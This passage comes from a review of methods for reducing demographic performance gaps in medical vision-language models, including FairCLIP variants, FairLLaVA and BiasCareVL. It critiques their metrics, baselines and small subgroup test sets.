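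Raising the worse-served group's AUC to 0.82 would give a higher equity-scaled score, 0.82. But improving a model for a neglected group is harder than making it worse for everyone else. A paper should therefore report each group's AUC and miss rate before and after the change, and readers should be wary of a higher equity-scaled score if any group's results have dropped.

### Filtering out bad pairs

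Robust FairCLIP, from Bansal and colleagues, keeps FairCLIP's penalty and adds a filter for faulty image-note pairs. It records each pair's average past loss, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages, and gives less weight to pairs whose average falls outside the range μ − ασ to μ + βσ. A very high loss suggests that the note does not describe the image, perhaps because GPT-4 left out the important part.

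| Equity-scaled AUC, patients grouped by | CLIP | FairCLIP | Robust FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.568 | 0.657 | 0.659 |
| Sex | 0.599 | 0.647 | 0.664 |
| Ethnicity | 0.593 | 0.641 | 0.617 |
| Language | 0.575 | 0.595 | 0.586 |

Robust FairCLIP had the highest overall AUC (0.708), followed by FairCLIP (0.676) and CLIP (0.637). Part of this lead may come from a weak baseline, since CLIP reached 0.701 in Bakker and colleagues' tests after further training without any penalty or filter.

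The gains also went mostly to the larger groups. For non-Hispanic patients, the AUC rose from 0.639 with CLIP to 0.714 with Robust FairCLIP. For Hispanic patients, it stayed at 0.566, below the 0.623 reached with FairCLIP. The test included only about 80 Hispanic patients, but the filter itself could produce such a pattern. A pair can have a high loss because the note is wrong or because the patient is unlike most others in the data. The filter can't distinguish the two, so it may give less weight to patients to whom GroupDRO would give more.

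Bansal and colleagues' formulas track whole batches of 32 pairs, so the filter could also reduce the weight of 31 good pairs because of one bad note. The weight outside the band is the height of a normal curve, which can be greater than 1 if σ is small. The formula could then increase a weight that it is supposed to reduce.

### Rewriting the notes

Elhabebe and colleagues changed the text instead. For each note, they had a language model write one version with no demographic details and five with details chosen at random, so the same eye findings might belong to a 65-year-old Black woman in one version and a 40-year-old Asian man in another. An extra loss trains the text encoder to represent different versions of a patient's note similarly, and so to ignore the demographic details. For the images, they combined adversarial removal of demographic information with a second penalty on it. They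 used a single model to cover race, sex, ethnicity and language.

They report smaller gaps on Harvard-FairVLMed. The advantage carried over to a private dataset of colour photographs of the eye, where diagnostic performance stayed competitive, by their account. This gives some support to Yang and colleagues' finding that hiding demographic information helps at other hospitals. But this is only one transfer for one disease, and other researchers can't check the private data.

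Rewriting the notes may also create more false mismatches. Without the demographic details, one note states only that the patient has not been diagnosed with glaucoma, which is true of many other patients.

### Patients in several groups at once

A model can have similar error rates for men and women, and for Black and white patients, and still make less certain predictions for Black women. Mehda and colleagues call this the certainty gap. Patients who belong to several minority groups are more likely to have scores near the cut-off, where a small change in the image can turn a correct diagnosis into a missed one.

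CMAC-MMD, a method from 2025, adds a penalty aimed at this gap. Its name refers to the maximum mean discrepancy, another way to measure how far apart two sets of scores are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are scores from one group, y and y′ are scores from the other, and k is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. Mehda and colleagues cite a reported reduction of about 48% in the zone of uncertainty for patients in several groups.

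That measure is close to what the penalty targets, so it is weaker evidence than a drop in missed diagnoses would be. The choice of distance probably matters little, since Bakker and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn distance in FairCLIP with MMD and performance did not change. If CMAC-MMD does work better than FairCLIP, this is more likely because it compares certainty in combined groups. A drawback of dividing patients this finely is that a batch may contain only one or two people from the rarest combinations, or none.

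### Four ways of fine-tuning

Most hospitals will fine-tune an existing image-text model on their own labels rather than train one from scratch, so it matters whether fine-tuning can close the gaps between groups.

Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, tested CLIP and three medical models (GLoRIA, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP). They built a balanced set of 1,200 NIH X-rays with six diseases and nearly equal numbers of men and women under and over 60. They adapted each model by training a single new layer on top, a small network on top, a few added weights inside the image encoder (a method called LoRA), or the whole encoder.

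MedCLIP with its whole encoder retrained had the best accuracy after fine-tuning, at only 59.6%. Its average F1 score was 71.1% for younger men and 52.0% for younger women, although the training data was balanced. MedCLIP's gap between men and women, measured as the average of the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rates, grew from 2.3 to 6.8 percentage points, while GLoRIA's fell from 2.9 to 1.4.

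Mehda and colleagues base their claim that gaps survived further training on this audit, but the audit does not fully support it. Sun and colleagues compare fairness only before and after retraining the whole encoder, and the gaps for GLoRIA generally narrowed.

The test set is also too small to measure changes of this size reliably. It has 240 images (a fifth of 1,200), or about 20 per disease for each sex. A model that finds 60% of cases in both sexes would still show a gap of about 7 points on this measure by chance. The larger difference between younger men and younger women is harder to dismiss as chance, but the audit is not good evidence that fine-tuning leaves gaps in place.

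### FairLLaVA

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, report that fine-tuning can narrow gaps in models that write radiology reports. They leave the image encoder and the main language model unchanged and train only the connector between them and some LoRA weights. Training alternates between two steps:

1. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's age group, sex and race from the language model's internal signals.
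2. With that classifier fixed, the added weights change so that the classifier's estimate for a patient fits that patient no better than it fits other patients in the batch. The model also continues to learn to write reports.

The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a strong report-writing model, on MIMIC-CXR. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in the generated report match those in the original. GREEN uses a language model to judge clinically significant errors. Both scores have a maximum of 100. A gap is the difference between the scores of the best and worst groups.

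| | LLaVA-Rad, RadGraph-F1 | FairLLaVA, RadGraph-F1 | LLaVA-Rad, GREEN | FairLLaVA, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 29.8 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Gap by race | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Gap by age | 20.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Gap by sex | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Most gaps narrowed, but the reports became slightly worse overall. The gap by race widened on GREEN, the measure closer to clinical harm, but this is uncertain because the test set includes only 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients. The gaps hardly changed on PadChest, where the GREEN gap between age groups was 31.5 points with LLaVA-Rad and 30.5 with FairLLaVA.

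Bhosale and colleagues' main results use an equity-scaled score that divides the overall score by 1 plus the gap in points. This penalises gaps far more heavily than the equity-scaled AUC does. A model that scores 40 with a gap of 3 points would get 10, the same as a model that scores 10 for everyone. When GREEN scores are adjusted for gaps between racial groups, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B gets 5.6 and FairLLaVA gets 3.1, even though FairLLaVA's reports score more than twice as high overall. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the equity-scaled score can favour weak models, and they publish the plain gaps in a supplement, which is more useful for comparing models.

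Older methods did badly in the same test. Resampling widened the GREEN gap by race to 15.3 points. Adversarial removal with a classifier trained in advance reduced the overall GREEN score to 9.4, and Bhosale and colleagues think the model lost much of its medical knowledge. They may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others. Still, a team that has had success with DANN on a simple classifier may find that it works less well on a model that writes reports.

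### BiasCareVL

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, take a different approach that needs no demographic labels. Their model, BiasCareVL, learned from 3.44 million samples and gives extra weight to images it finds difficult. For each image where the model has to outline an organ or lesion, the program calculates:

u = 0.5 × (1 − s) + outline error

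weight = exp(u)

Here s is the similarity between the outlined area and the text. An easy image with s = 0.6 and an outline error of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.35, while a hard one with s = 0.2 and an error of 0.6 gets 2.72. This weighting is nearly the opposite of Robust FairCLIP's filter and has the opposite risk, because it also gives extra weight to images whose reference outline is wrong.

On chest X-rays, BiasCareVL's accuracy differed by 1.2 percentage points between racial groups and by 5.7 between age groups. For three radiologists working without AI, the differences were 2.7 to 2.9 points by race and 11.8 to 14.4 by age.

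These results do not show that the weighting made the model fairer, because Li and colleagues compare BiasCareVL with radiologists rather than with the same model trained without the weighting. The weights also apply only to the outlining task, so any effect on chest diagnoses would be indirect. When radiologists used BiasCareVL, their differences between age groups shrank to 8.5 to 10.8 points, still larger than the model's own.

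### Whether bias has to be removed in pretraining

Mehda and colleagues hypothesise that bias becomes fixed in the encoder during contrastive training, so developers would have to remove it at that stage. Whether this is true depends on what is wrong with the encoder.

If an encoder gives a small effusion and a clear lung the same embedding in older women, fixing the error requires retraining the encoder. If the embedding encodes both the effusion and the patient's age, a later layer can learn to use the effusion and ignore the age. Classifiers can predict age, sex and race from embeddings, but this is evidence only of the second, milder problem.

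Several results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs, without any attempt at fairness, and still closed the gaps in Boston by training the whole network with GroupDRO or DANN. FairLLaVA narrowed most gaps on MIMIC-CXR without changing its image encoder. In dermatology, further training on a few hundred varied photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin. None of these results shows that the gaps would stay closed at another hospital, and Yang and colleagues found that closing them where a model was trained is a poor guide to whether they stay closed elsewhere.

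Correcting the contrastive stage has not been shown to work better so far. FairCLIP, Robust FairCLIP and FairEnc all start from a model already trained on general images and continue training on about 7,000 image-text pairs from one eye dataset, although they are often described as fair pretraining. The reproduction did not find the benefits reported for FairCLIP. To test whether applying a fairness penalty earlier works better, researchers could train two copies of an encoder on MIMIC-CXR, one with the penalty from the start and one with it only during later fine-tuning, and compare miss rates for each group at several outside hospitals.

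Until someone does this, a hospital with labelled scans has little reason to wait for a fairer encoder. It can fine-tune several versions with ordinary training, GroupDRO and DANN, and reject any that make the results clearly worse for one of its patient groups. If several of the remaining versions have similar AUCs, Yang and colleagues' results support choosing the one whose embeddings reveal least about the patient's group. The hospital should then set the cut-off and check the calibration again, because these methods can change the predicted probabilities.
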